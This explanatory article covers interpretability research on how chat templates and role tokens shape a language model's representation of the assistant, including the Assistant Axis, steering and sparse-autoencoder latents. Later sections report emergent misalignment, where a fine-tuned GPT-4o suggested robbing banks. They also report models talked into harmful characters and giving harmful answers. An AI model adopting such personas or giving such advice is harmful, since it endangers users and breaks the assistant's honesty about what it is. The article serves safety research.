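# How far a language model's representation of the assistant depends on its chat template and role tokens

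## What a chat template adds and what it means to represent the assistant

A chat template is the fixed format that turns a conversation with a language model into one string of text. The string contains whatever the developer, the user and the model have written so far, plus special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. A token is the unit in which a model handles text, and can be a word, a piece of a word, or a marker that doesn't stand for any word. Like every language model, a chat model takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. It writes the assistant's reply by repeating this prediction, starting from a string that ends where the reply should begin.

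Researchers have found patterns of activity that appear when a language model answers as an assistant rather than as, say, a pirate or a diarist. These patterns might depend on the template's markers, in which case removing the markers could switch the assistant off and forging them could switch it on. Or they might come mostly from the content, a question followed by a helpful answer, with the markers as one cue among several.

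### One conversation as a string

Suppose a developer writes the instruction "Answer in one word." and a user then asks "What is the capital of France?" The developer's instruction is the system prompt, text that sets how the assistant should behave before the user types anything. Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, uses a format called ChatML, which Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes. Gemma, Google's family of open models, uses one format up to Gemma 3 and another from Gemma 4 on. The table lists the parts of the conversation in order for each format, with words in place of the actual markers.

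| Stretch of the string | Qwen3 (ChatML) | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | start marker, the word "system", line break, instruction, end marker, line break | no turn of its own | start marker, the word "system", line break, instruction, end marker, line break |
| The question | start marker, "user", line break, question, end marker, line break | start marker, "user", line break, instruction, blank line, question, end marker, line break | start marker, "user", line break, question, end marker, line break |
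| The opening of the reply | start marker, "assistant", line break | start marker, "model", line break | start marker, "model", line break |

The start and end markers are turn delimiters. The words "system", "user", "assistant" and "model" are role markers because they name the speaker. The line breaks around them are also template tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* page shows the template of the older Qwen2, which has one line break after the role name and another after the end marker. The last row of the table is the assistant header, the part of the template just before the first word of the reply. Counting each marker, role name and line break as one token, the Qwen string has thirteen template tokens, about as many as the instruction and the question combined.

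Qwen's chat template marks turns with special tokens but names the role with an ordinary English word. Of the 151,646 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, 151,643 come from ordinary text, and the other three mark the start of a turn, the end of a turn and the end of a document. The word "assistant" in a Qwen header therefore carries whatever associations the model learned from books and web pages, while the start marker almost never appears outside the template. Gemma's header uses "model" instead, which in most English text concerns cars, fashion or statistics. If the same feature turns up at both headers, the everyday meaning of "assistant" can't fully explain it.

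Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, warns that without the header a chat model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Not every format has a header, though. The guide compares two chat models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One model's format names each speaker. The other's puts a pair of markers around the user's message and nothing before the reply, so the marker that closes the user's turn also has to signal the start of the reply.

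### Where the system prompt goes, and what else the template adds

Qwen's template puts the system prompt in its own turn at the start of the string. Gemma had no system role up to version 3, and according to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, developers should put such instructions in the first user turn. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* introduces new delimiters and a separate system turn, so what papers on Gemma 2 or 3 report about "Gemma's template" no longer applies to the current models.

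When a conversation has no system prompt, the Qwen2 template adds a system turn with the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." The word "assistant" then appears twice in the string, and removing the template also removes a description of the assistant along with the markers. Qwen dropped this default message with Qwen3, but some system text seems to have returned with Qwen3.8. The Qwen model card for the 27-billion-parameter version lists a "reasoning effort" setting, which is at its highest level by default. According to nrrso's *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM*, a community project, the official template applies this setting by writing an instruction into the system turn. A commenter on the Qwen model page reached the same view, but neither account is official. Alibaba has also released a newer model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input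 and million-token context* (2026), and its template may differ again.

Headers have also grown longer, because recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer and the template puts markers around that reasoning. The Qwen3 string in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* adds an empty reasoning block after the header's line break. In Qwen3.8, according to nrrso, the header normally ends inside a block that is already open. For Gemma 4, a user's post on the Google page for the 31-billion-parameter model lists four cases. On an ordinary turn, the header stops at the line break if reasoning is on and adds an empty block if it is off. After the result of a tool call (the output of a program the model has invoked), the template opens a block if reasoning is on and adds nothing if it is off. Anyone who measures "the last token of the header" may therefore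 be measuring a line break in one run and a closing marker in the next.

Another user, posting on the Google page for the 26-billion-parameter model, noticed that the template leaves the empty block out of assistant turns already in the history. Training on turns without the block gave a loss of about 12.5 at the first word of the reply, roughly what random guessing over the whole vocabulary would give. With the block in place, the loss fell to between 2 and 3. This is one person's small test, and it measured next-word prediction rather than the model's internal representation of the assistant. Still, it suggests that a chat model's predictions at the start of a reply can depend heavily on the exact template.

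### Base models and chat models

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further, on conversations in a template, to answer as an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. The difference reflects everything the training changed, so we can't tell from this example how much of it is due to the template.

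According to Qwen, its base models have not learned the chat template. A researcher can still give them a string in ChatML, but they will have learned little or nothing about the delimiters, whereas "user" and "assistant" are words they have learned well. The template is a convention the developer chooses during later training. Google, for example, tells people who fine-tune a pretrained Gemma model that they may use any scheme of markers, as long as they keep using it afterwards.

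### Activations, layers and causal attention

The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, so the short string about France, at about 25 tokens, yields around 1,600 activations of 5,120 numbers each.

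Information moves between tokens through attention, which lets the model compute the new vector at one token partly from the vectors at others. In a causal model those others can only be earlier ones. If $h_t^{(l)}$ is the activation at token $t$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_t^{(l)} = F_l\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(l-1)}\big),$$

and nothing from token $t+1$ onward appears on the right. (Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.8-27B replace ordinary attention with a mechanism that keeps a running summary of the text so far, but that too works only from left to right.)

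Two prompts that open with the same ten tokens therefore have the same activations at those tokens, whatever follows, so the order of the template matters. In Gemma 3, the first "user" marker comes before the developer's instruction, so its activation can't reflect that instruction. But in Qwen3 and Gemma 4, the marker comes after the system turn, so its activation can vary with what the developer wrote.

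The last token of the assistant header is the best-placed token in the prompt for collecting information, because it comes after all the others and the model computes the first token of the reply from its final state. In the example, attention can combine three pieces of information there: the question is about France, the answer should be a single word, and an assistant is about to give it. Later tokens of the reply can draw on the header's activations, but they can also attend directly to the question and the instruction, so this information doesn't have to pass through the header.

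### Tools for looking inside

A direction is a vector in the space of activations along which some property increases. If $d$ is a direction of length 1 and $h$ is the activation at a token, the dot product $d \cdot h$ measures the amount of the property at that token. For example, it might be 8 at the assistant header and 1 in the middle of a recipe. The Assistant Axis is one such direction, and it runs from the average of many role-played characters to the model's default assistant.

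A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations whose labels they know. A role probe, for instance, might learn from thousands of activations from user and assistant turns, then predict which kind of turn a new activation came from. When a probe does well, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without any labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, $h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$, where $b$ is a constant vector and most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero. Each entry is a latent, with a direction $d_i$ and a strength $a_i$ at every token. One latent might switch on at the names of cities and another at offers of help, though it is researchers who supply those descriptions, by reading the texts where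 the latent is strong, and they can get them wrong. (A crosscoder learns one such dictionary for two models at once.)

The remaining two tools interfere with the model while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, $h \to h + \alpha d$. If a model imitating a pirate stops talking like one when a researcher adds an "assistant" direction, the direction has some influence on behaviour, at least at that strength. A large enough $\alpha$ will ruin the text whatever the direction, so steering results need a control.

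Patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose the model answers in pirate speech under one system prompt and in plain English under another. A researcher repeats the pirate run but, at one layer, replaces the activation at the last header token with the one from the plain run. If the reply is now in plain English, the difference between the two runs passed through that token at that layer.

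### Location, necessity and sufficiency

These tools can test whether an assistant feature (a latent or direction with an identifiable meaning) depends on the template, which can refer to three separate claims. Location means that the feature is most active at template tokens. Necessity means that removing those tokens weakens the feature. Sufficiency means that restoring the tokens, or only their activations, brings it back.

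Papers often report location, since it takes no more than running the model and looking. It is tempting to read the other two into it. An invented case shows why that would be a mistake. Imagine a latent that goes with helpful answering, and suppose a researcher measures its strength in five texts:

| Text | Strength at the last header token | Average strength over the words after it |
|---|---|---|
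| A question and its answer, full template | 10 | 4 |
| The same question and answer, no template | no header | 4 |
| A ship's diary, no template | no header | 0 |
| The same diary with an assistant header halfway through | 2 | 0 |
| The same, with the header's activation copied from the first text | 10 | 0 |

In this imaginary model, the claim about location holds, since the latent peaks at the header. But the header isn't necessary, because the latent is just as strong on the words of the answer without the template. Nor is it sufficient, because neither the header tokens nor a copy of their activation has any effect on the diary. The latent responds to the content. The model recomputes it at every word of the answer from the question and the wording, and the header happens to be where the cue is strongest.

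Researchers have to compare either tokens that occur in both runs, such as the words of the reply, or the model's behaviour. If they compare "10 at the header" in the original run with "4 in the answer" after removing the header, they will find a drop that has nothing to do with whether the header is necessary. The last two rows differ because the model computes the activations of inserted tokens from the surrounding diary, whereas patching imports a state that the diary would never have produced. A feature could well return under patching but not when the researcher restores only the tokens.

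An assistant header is necessary but not sufficient for a feature that requires both the header and a question. If either a header or a helpful tone can produce the feature, the header is sufficient but not necessary, and an experimenter who only removes headers from helpful conversations will wrongly conclude that headers make no difference. Most real features will fall between these cases. Removing the template might reduce a feature's strength from 4 to 3 rather than to 0, so the size of the change matters as much as its direction.

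## How to measure the assistant and design the test

To test how far the assistant depends on its template, a researcher has to choose what to measure, which tokens to measure it at, and which runs to compare. The researcher then needs controls to rule out other explanations for any difference between the runs. The measure comes first because it limits which comparisons make sense.

One measure, the Assistant Axis, comes with unusually complete instructions for computing it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) computed it for three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

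### Constructing the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measure the assistant by recording a model's activations while it answers as itself and while it plays many other characters, then taking the difference between the two averages. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up 275 roles, including editors, gamers, oracles and ghosts. Each role has five system prompts that tell the model to play it. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" The model answers every question under each of a role's five prompts, which gives 5 × 240 = 1,200 responses per role. For the default assistant, they asked the same questions under four neutral instructions, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt, which also gives 1,200 responses.

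Chat models don't always play the role they are given. Qwen3, for example, had a system prompt to act as an economist, but when the user asked where it came from, it answered that it was a language model developed at Alibaba. Lu and colleagues therefore had a second language model, GPT-4.1 mini, grade every response as full role-play, partial role-play (the model still calls itself an AI) or no role-play. They kept a role at a given grade if at least ten responses received that grade, so "robot" could have one vector for full role-play and another for partial role-play.

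For each role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of its responses, which gives the role vector. The axis at layer $l$ is then

$$a^{(l)} = \bar h^{(l)}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar h^{(l)}_r ,$$

where $\bar h^{(l)}_r$ is the vector of role $r$, $R$ is the set of roles that the model played fully, and $\bar h^{(l)}_{\text{default}}$ is the same kind of average for the default assistant. They computed this at every layer and used the middle one for most of their analysis.

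In an invented two-dimensional example, the default assistant averages (6, 1), a pirate (2, 3) and a ghost (0, 1). The two characters' mean is (1, 2), and subtracting it from the assistant's average gives the axis, (5, −1). With the axis scaled to length 1, the dot product with it is about 5.7 for the assistant, 1.4 for the pirate and −0.2 for the ghost. This dot product is the projection onto the axis, and it measures how assistant-like a response is.

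The default and role-played responses both come from a chat model working inside its template, so the subtraction cancels whatever the template adds equally to both. The way the axis is built therefore doesn't make it a template detector. If the projection falls when a researcher removes the template, the drop is a finding about the model rather than an artifact of how the axis was made.

Some evidence also suggests that the axis reflects a real division among characters. Lu and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors alone to find the direction along which they vary most. This direction, the first component, had bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other, and the arrangement was nearly the same in all three models (correlations above 0.92). When they projected the default assistant onto it, the assistant fell almost at the consultants'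 end of the range.

The cosine similarity between this component and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.71 is strong agreement. However, it still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions are not interchangeable. Part of the agreement may come from including partial role-play vectors in the component analysis, since the model still talks as an AI in those responses.

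Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction over the principal component for replications. In an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component didn't put the default assistant at either end. They also report that the components of their "persona space" account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat responses. The rest presumably comes from differences in topic and wording.

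### Steering chat models along the axis

A direction might separate characters well without affecting what the model does, so Lu and colleagues tested the axis by adding it to the activations at every token in a middle layer. They set its strength relative to the typical length of an activation at that layer. They chose 50 roles that the models normally play while admitting to being an AI, such as lawyer and debugger, and combined four system prompts for each role with five questions like "Who are you?"

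Pushing the models away from the assistant made all three more likely to drop the AI identity and take on the character's. Qwen tended to adopt human identities. In the debugger role, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, and Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones about equally often. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose in any role.

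Steering a model towards the assistant should make it harder to talk into playing harmful characters. Lu and colleagues tried this on 1,100 prompts that assign such a character and then ask for something harmful. Without steering, 65% to 89% of the models' responses were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they got the question without the character. Steering significantly reduced the harmful share, mostly because the models gave harmless answers and only occasionally because they refused. Some of the harmless answers look more vague than principled, though. When the prompt asked Qwen, playing a hacker, how to evade detection, the steered model recommended strong passwords and multi-factor authentication.

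They also tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0),$$

with $v$ the axis at length 1. If $\tau$ is 4 and the projection is 1, the formula adds $3v$ and brings the projection back up to 4. If the projection is already 6, nothing changes. Capping several layers at once in Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on four standard benchmarks. (Anthropic, the company where several members of the team work, gives roughly 50% in its own summary.) The team picked the best of many settings on these same tests, so the figure is probably a little flattering.

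These results are good evidence that the axis affects which character a chat model plays. But Lu and colleagues compared it only with the first principal component, which is closely related to it, and report no runs with a random direction. That control would be especially useful for the mystical prose at high strengths, since steering equally hard in a random direction might also produce it.

### What an average over the response leaves out

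To score a response of $T$ tokens, a researcher averages the projection over all of them:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a \cdot h_t .$$

The result measures how assistant-like the response is, but it doesn't show which prompt tokens made it so. Each $h_t$ can depend on any earlier token, and the average combines all of these influences.

Averaging the projection also hides which parts of a response are most assistant-like. For example, a hypothetical 100-token response with a projection of 5 throughout has the same average as one that starts at 14 for ten tokens and drops to 4 for the remaining ninety. Plotting the projection token by token would distinguish them, but a spike at the start wouldn't prove that the header caused it. The opening words of a response are often the most formulaic, and "Certainly! Here is" may be assistant-like regardless of the header.

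Content affects the score even when the template stays fixed. Lu and colleagues simulated long conversations with the same template at every turn. The projection stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding, but fell steadily when the user wanted something like therapy or kept pressing the model about its own nature. A simple regression using only the meaning of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection of the next response. So the template isn't enough to hold a model at the assistant end, and if a study changes the template and lets the content change too, we can't tell which of them moved the score.

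A chat model usually writes a different response without its template, and different words produce different activations. One way to avoid this problem is to fix the response in advance and measure the activations as the model reads the same text in both formats. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they ran base Gemma over responses that the chat model had written. This method shows how the format affects the representation, but a complete study would also let the model generate freely to see how the format affects behaviour.

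Other measures are narrower. A single latent measures one dictionary entry at one token. A direction for one manner of speaking, such as "I'm just an AI" disclaimers, measures only that manner. A role probe measures whether the role whose tags enclose the text can be identified from the activations, regardless of how the text sounds.

### Choosing the tokens

A study of where assistant features are active needs to measure them at specific tokens rather than average across tokens. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for latents in Gemma 3 4B at the five template tokens between the user's message and the response (from the end marker to the line break after "model"), and at the pronouns "you" in the user's message and "I" in the response.

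The five template tokens occur once in every conversation at that point, which makes them easy to compare. Pronouns are harder because their number varies between responses. Danilov and colleagues recorded each latent at the pronoun where it was strongest, so a response with twelve pronouns has more chances at a high value than a response with one. To compensate, they kept a latent only if it was active in at least 60% of samples, while the threshold at the template tokens was 40%. That seems reasonable, but a character who talks about himself a lot will still have some advantage.

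Removing the template removes its tokens, so a comparison of formats has to use the words of the question and the response. It also moves those words earlier in the string, which can affect the comparison because the model encodes position.

### Weights and format

A typical comparison of a base model with an assistant gives the base model plain text and the chat model its template, so the two runs differ in both weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and prompt format. Separating the two effects requires testing all four combinations of weights and format. The numbers below are invented. Each is the average projection onto the Assistant Axis over the words of one fixed response.

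| Weights | Plain text | Template | Effect of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Chat | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| Effect of chat training | +3 | +6 | |

Chat training raises the score by 3 in plain text. The template raises it by 1 in the base model. If the two simply added up, the chat model with its template would score 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. It actually scores 9, and the extra 3 is the interaction. Writing $Y$ for the score, with subscripts for weights and format,

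$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{\text{chat, template}} - Y_{\text{chat, plain}}) - (Y_{\text{base, template}} - Y_{\text{base, plain}}) = 4 - 1 = 3.$$

Taking the differences down the columns instead of along the rows gives the same answer, 6 − 3 = 3.

In this invented case, a base model in plain text and a chat model in its template differ by 7 points. Chat training alone accounts for 3 points. The template alone accounts for 1, perhaps because it contains the word "assistant". The other 3 appear only when a model that has learned the template is given it. This interaction best fits the idea of an assistant tied to its tokens.

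It would be tempting to add that five ninths of the assistant survives the removal of the template. But a projection has no natural zero, so ratios like this mean nothing until the researcher has a reference point. Training may also have shifted every activation along the axis, including those for texts that have nothing to do with assistants. Suppose an encyclopedia entry in plain text scores 0 in the base model and 2 in the chat model. Relative to that entry, the fixed response scores 2 in the base model and 3 in the chat model when both get plain text, so only one of training's three points is specific to the assistant. The interaction stays at 3, since subtracting a constant from each row doesn't affect it. (None of this helps if the axis means something different in the two models, which a researcher has to check separately.)

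Whether an interaction appears can depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or odds. Suppose, in another invented case, that the template raises the share of responses with a disclaimer from 5% to 10% in a base model and from 50% to 68% in a chat model. The increase is 13 percentage points larger in the chat model (18 − 5), but the odds of a disclaimer roughly double in both models, so there is almost no interaction in odds. A paper that claims an interaction in rates near 0% or 100% should report it in both percentage points and odds.

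### When the base model never sees the template

The cell that studies tend to leave out is the base model with the template. With the invented numbers above, a researcher without that cell has 2, 5 and 9. The effect of training in plain text is still 3, and the effect of the template in the chat model is still 4. What has gone is any way of telling whether chat training gave the template its effect. Very different values for the missing cell fit the same three measurements:

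| Base model with template, if measured | Effect of the template in the base model | Interaction | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | The template has no effect until training gives it one |
| 3 | +1 | 3 | A little of the effect is there before training |
| 6 | +4 | 0 | The template works just as well before training |

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) measured how often eight pairs of base and chat models, with up to 9 billion parameters, gave "I'm just an AI" disclaimers when asked about themselves. The rate was 12% for base models in plain text, 36% for chat models in plain text and 53% for chat models with the template. The paper describes its design as crossing weights with format, but it didn't test base models with the template. The template does matter in chat models, since adding it raised the rate from 36% to 53% with the same weights. But without the missing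 condition, we can't tell how much of that 17-point increase depends on chat training. All of it does if base models with the template would have stayed at 12%, and none of it does, at least in percentage points, if they would have reached 29%.

Skipping this cell is understandable, because a base model that receives unfamiliar delimiters may ramble or produce unusable text. This is a serious problem when the test measures behaviour, but it matters less when the model only reads a fixed response and generates nothing.

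Plain labels offer a useful halfway format. The researcher writes "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" before the response, in ordinary text with no special tokens. Base models have read plenty of interviews and scripts laid out like this, so they can be expected to recognise a dialogue. Adding the labels to the invented example gives a third column:

| Weights | Plain text | "User:" and "Assistant:" | Template |
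|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Chat | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The labels add 2 points in both models, so their effect was already present before chat training. Moving from labels to the full template lowers the base model's score by 1 point and raises the chat model's by 2. The whole 3-point interaction therefore comes from this step, which introduces the special tokens. If the researcher had compared only plain text with the template, the base model's score would have risen from 2 to 3, and the model would have seemed to have hardly any notion of an assistant in a dialogue.

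The formats should also contain the same instructions, so if the template inserts a default system message, the plain version needs that message too.

### Random directions of the same length

The usual control for steering is to draw a random direction, scale it to the same length as the direction of interest and repeat the experiment with it. If both have the same effect, the effect does not depend on what the original direction represents.

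Maczan ran this control on a disclaimer direction in three models. The random direction had very little effect in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points, which he can't explain. Subtracting the disclaimer direction itself lowered Qwen's rate by only 10 points, from 40% to 30%, so that drop is no evidence that the direction has anything to do with disclaimers in that model. Adding the direction raised the rate by 30 points, the opposite of the random direction's effect, which is still some evidence of a connection. Testing twenty random directions instead of one would help show whether a 25-point change is normal for this model.

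Random numbers make a rather easy opponent, because real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most others. Danilov and colleagues used randomly chosen latents from the sparse autoencoder instead, which are at least directions that activations tend to contain. They needed them for a second problem, which arises when researchers steer with one direction and measure the effect along another. If $d$ is the steering direction and $a$ the axis, then

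$$a \cdot (h + \alpha d) = a \cdot h + \alpha\,(a \cdot d).$$

The last term comes only from the overlap between the two vectors. If both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.3, steering at strength 10 raises the score by 3 before the model has computed anything in response, and the residual stream carries that shift to later layers. Danilov and colleagues used the random latents to estimate the shift from overlap alone, then subtracted it. Their axis was the difference between reading neutral prompts without a system prompt and reading them with a persona assigned. The latents they tested still moved the model along that axis after the correction.

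### The same text under different labels

In real conversations, users tend to write short questions and assistants long, tidy answers. A classifier trained on such turns may learn to tell questions from answers without using the role markers. An experimenter can control for this by placing the same sentence in the user's turn in one run and in the assistant's turn in another, so that only the label differs.

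Danilov and colleagues applied the same principle to system prompts. In two thirds of their assistant and role-play samples, the user's text was identical in both settings and only the prefix "You are X." differed. In the other third, the user expresses an emotion towards the model, and the text contained details specific to each character. They then changed the prefix to "You're" or "Respond as" and kept only the latents at the template tokens that were still active in at least 40% of samples. This test would remove a latent that responds to the words "You are" rather than to the character.

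Even when the message text is identical across roles, a template may add something to assistant messages only. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) checks for this in Qwen3.8-27B, whose template puts an empty reasoning block into earlier assistant messages but not into user or system messages. With reasoning off, the model's probability of answering "you" for its own earlier messages was 0.79 with the block and 0.10 without it. Without this check, the effect of the template's block would have looked like an effect of the word "assistant". With reasoning on, the model still answered "you" for 63% of its own messages when the block was removed.

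The same study tested gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models, by masking the two extra template tokens so that no later token could attend to them. It also numbered the later tokens' positions as if the two weren't there, which accounts for the shift that deleting them would cause. The share of "you" answers fell from 77% to 61% in the 20-billion-parameter model and only from 97% to 94% in the 120-billion-parameter one. The extra tokens evidently matter much less in gpt-oss than in Qwen with reasoning off.

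### Broken output

A model that produces gibberish gives no disclaimers and doesn't claim to be an assistant, so a researcher who counts only these things could mistake a broken model for a complete success. Maczan tried several steering strengths and had a judge model mark incoherent responses. The results here are pooled over three chat models with their templates. Without steering, the disclaimer rate was 54%.

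| Steering strength | Rate after adding the direction | Rate after subtracting it | Broken responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 77% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 65% | 5% | 15% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At strength 6, either subtracting or adding the direction eliminates disclaimers entirely. Someone who tried only subtraction and didn't read the responses might have reported a perfect result. Maczan chose strength 2, where almost all the responses were still coherent.

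Lu and colleagues' grading scheme for role-play has a separate "nonsensical" category so that an incoherent response doesn't count as a new character. Experiments that remove or scramble the template without steering should include the same check, since a prompt unlike anything the model saw in training can also make it incoherent.

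## Where in the prompt assistant features are active

The easiest thing to measure about an assistant feature is where in a conversation it is strongest. In the clearest published case, it is strongest on the last token of the assistant header. OpenAI researchers found this while studying how training on bad advice can corrupt a model.

### A latent that peaks at the end of the header

A model trained to give bad advice in one field can become malicious in others, a side effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on wrong answers about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model's first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

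To see what the training changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million latents, at most 64 of which can be active at each token. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of text similar to the base model's pretraining data. They then ran it on the chat model before and after the bad-advice training, averaged each latent's activation over 44 open-ended prompts, and ranked the latents by how much that average changed.

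Unlike their paper, which is about the latents that rose, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 post by Tom Dupré la Tour, is about the ones that fell. OpenAI calls the latent that fell furthest the "assistant persona" feature. In conversations, it peaks on the last token of the assistant header, where it is more active than any other latent in the dictionary. It is also slightly active on the word "ChatGPT" in the system prompt, on "you" in the user's message and on many tokens of the reply.

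OpenAI writes this header as a role marker, the word "assistant" and a marker that opens the message. In the conversations Wang and colleagues print, the opening marker also comes before system and user messages, so the token alone can't explain the peak. The latent must depend on something earlier in the string, which could be the word "assistant", the question before it, or both.

The autoencoder learned its dictionary from a base model's activations on mostly ordinary documents, so this latent probably began as a representation of something in ordinary text, rather than as a template detector, and the chat model reuses it at its header. GPT-5 described the web documents that activate the latent most as "instructional explanatory content", and Dupré la Tour finds their tone similar to ChatGPT's.

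### The assistant, or just clear explanation?

OpenAI links the latent to the assistant for several reasons, including its effect on the model's writing. GPT-5 described the model's answers as "clear, neutral, practical advice" when OpenAI added the latent's direction and as "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when OpenAI subtracted it. OpenAI also had the model answer the same questions as the assistant and as a user, and the latent ranked ninth among those that were stronger in the assistant's answers.

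OpenAI also added the direction to misaligned models' activations at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the median activation length. This brought every model's misalignment score below 1%, and incoherent answers also stayed below 1%. The other latents that reduced misalignment all made the models less coherent.

These results could also fit a simpler description, in which the latent represents clear explanatory prose. A model probably explains less when it writes as a user, so a latent for explanation would also rank high in the comparison between assistant and user answers. A model with a less explanatory style would also likely write more creatively and whimsically, whichever role it writes in.

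Latents that have little to do with an assistant can also reduce misalignment. Among the ten that reduced it most, OpenAI lists one for grief-filled notices, one for quotations in official announcements and one for legal and financial jargon. All three share a sober tone, which may be enough to steer a model away from cartoonish villainy.

The same pattern appears in smaller open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four of them, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Compared with the same models trained on good advice, latents for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity were weaker. Vetter and colleagues then strengthened some of these latents again, with the following results for the models trained on medical advice:

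| Model | Latent they added | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims to be an assistant | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% |

Each test used eight questions with 30 answers each, so Llama's misaligned answers fell from 55 to 4 out of 240. The effect is large, and the latent does concern the assistant's identity. But a politeness latent restored good behaviour just as well in Gemma, so this ability is weak evidence that a latent represents the assistant.

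The comparison between assistant and user answers is more useful because it holds the questions fixed and changes who answers. Overall, OpenAI's evidence fits a latent for "clear, practical explanation" about as well as one for "the assistant as a character". The two may be hard to separate in a chat model, since the assistant mostly gives clear explanations. One test would be to ask the assistant for a whimsical poem and check the latent's activation at the header. If the activation stayed high, the latent would have more to do with who is speaking than with how they speak.

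### Template tokens in Gemma

OpenAI's post follows one latent through a conversation. Danilov and colleagues instead chose a set of tokens (the five template tokens before the reply, plus "you" and "I") and then looked at which latents in Gemma 3 4B were active there.

They compared three settings. In the first, the model answered 7,500 messages as itself. In the second, it answered 30,000 messages as one of four characters: Jamy, a janitor in a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and Poppy, a dog. In the third, it wrote 5,000 stories on request. Every user message in the first two settings expressed an emotion, and in the stories a character expressed one. They looked at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34.

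Their filters left only a small fraction of the latents:

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents active at the chosen tokens | 11,755 | 31,357 | 26,364 |
| Left after all the filters | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Of those, strongest at the header's last line break | 18 | 83 | 90 |
| Of those left, assistant-inducing | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Besides the filters for rare latents and for latents that depend on the wording of the instruction, Danilov and colleagues removed any latent that didn't visibly change the text when they steered with it. They also removed latents that were about equally common in all settings. For this they treated the model as itself, the four characters and the stories as six categories and computed

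$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is category $i$'s share of the latent's activity, based on how often the latent is active there. $H$ is 1 for a latent that is equally common in all six categories and 0 for one that occurs in a single category. They discarded everything above 0.95.

This filter removes any latent that activates at every header regardless of who is about to speak, because such a latent has an $H$ of 1. If Gemma has a latent that detects only the start of the model's turn, it can't appear in these results. The remaining latents show how activations at the header vary with the speaker, but not how much of the activity there is the same every time.

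The last line break of the header accounts for about a sixth of the surviving latents at layer 9 and nearly half at layer 22. Danilov and colleagues attribute this increase to latents for tone, such as one that makes any speaker sound childlike, and for concepts, such as heavy machinery. These latents largely carry information about how the particular speaker will talk. Assistant-inducing latents, which make a character behave like an assistant, become rarer with depth.

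### What role-played characters share with the assistant

Danilov and colleagues found 15 assistant-inducing latents across the three layers. Five concern the model's identity. When the researchers added one of these at layer 22, the character Lyra, an elven archivist, introduced herself as an assistant in a library spanning "three vast models". Another six add habits, such as offering help or asking whether there are any questions. The remaining four, all at layer 9, make the assistant explain how it would play the character or write the story.

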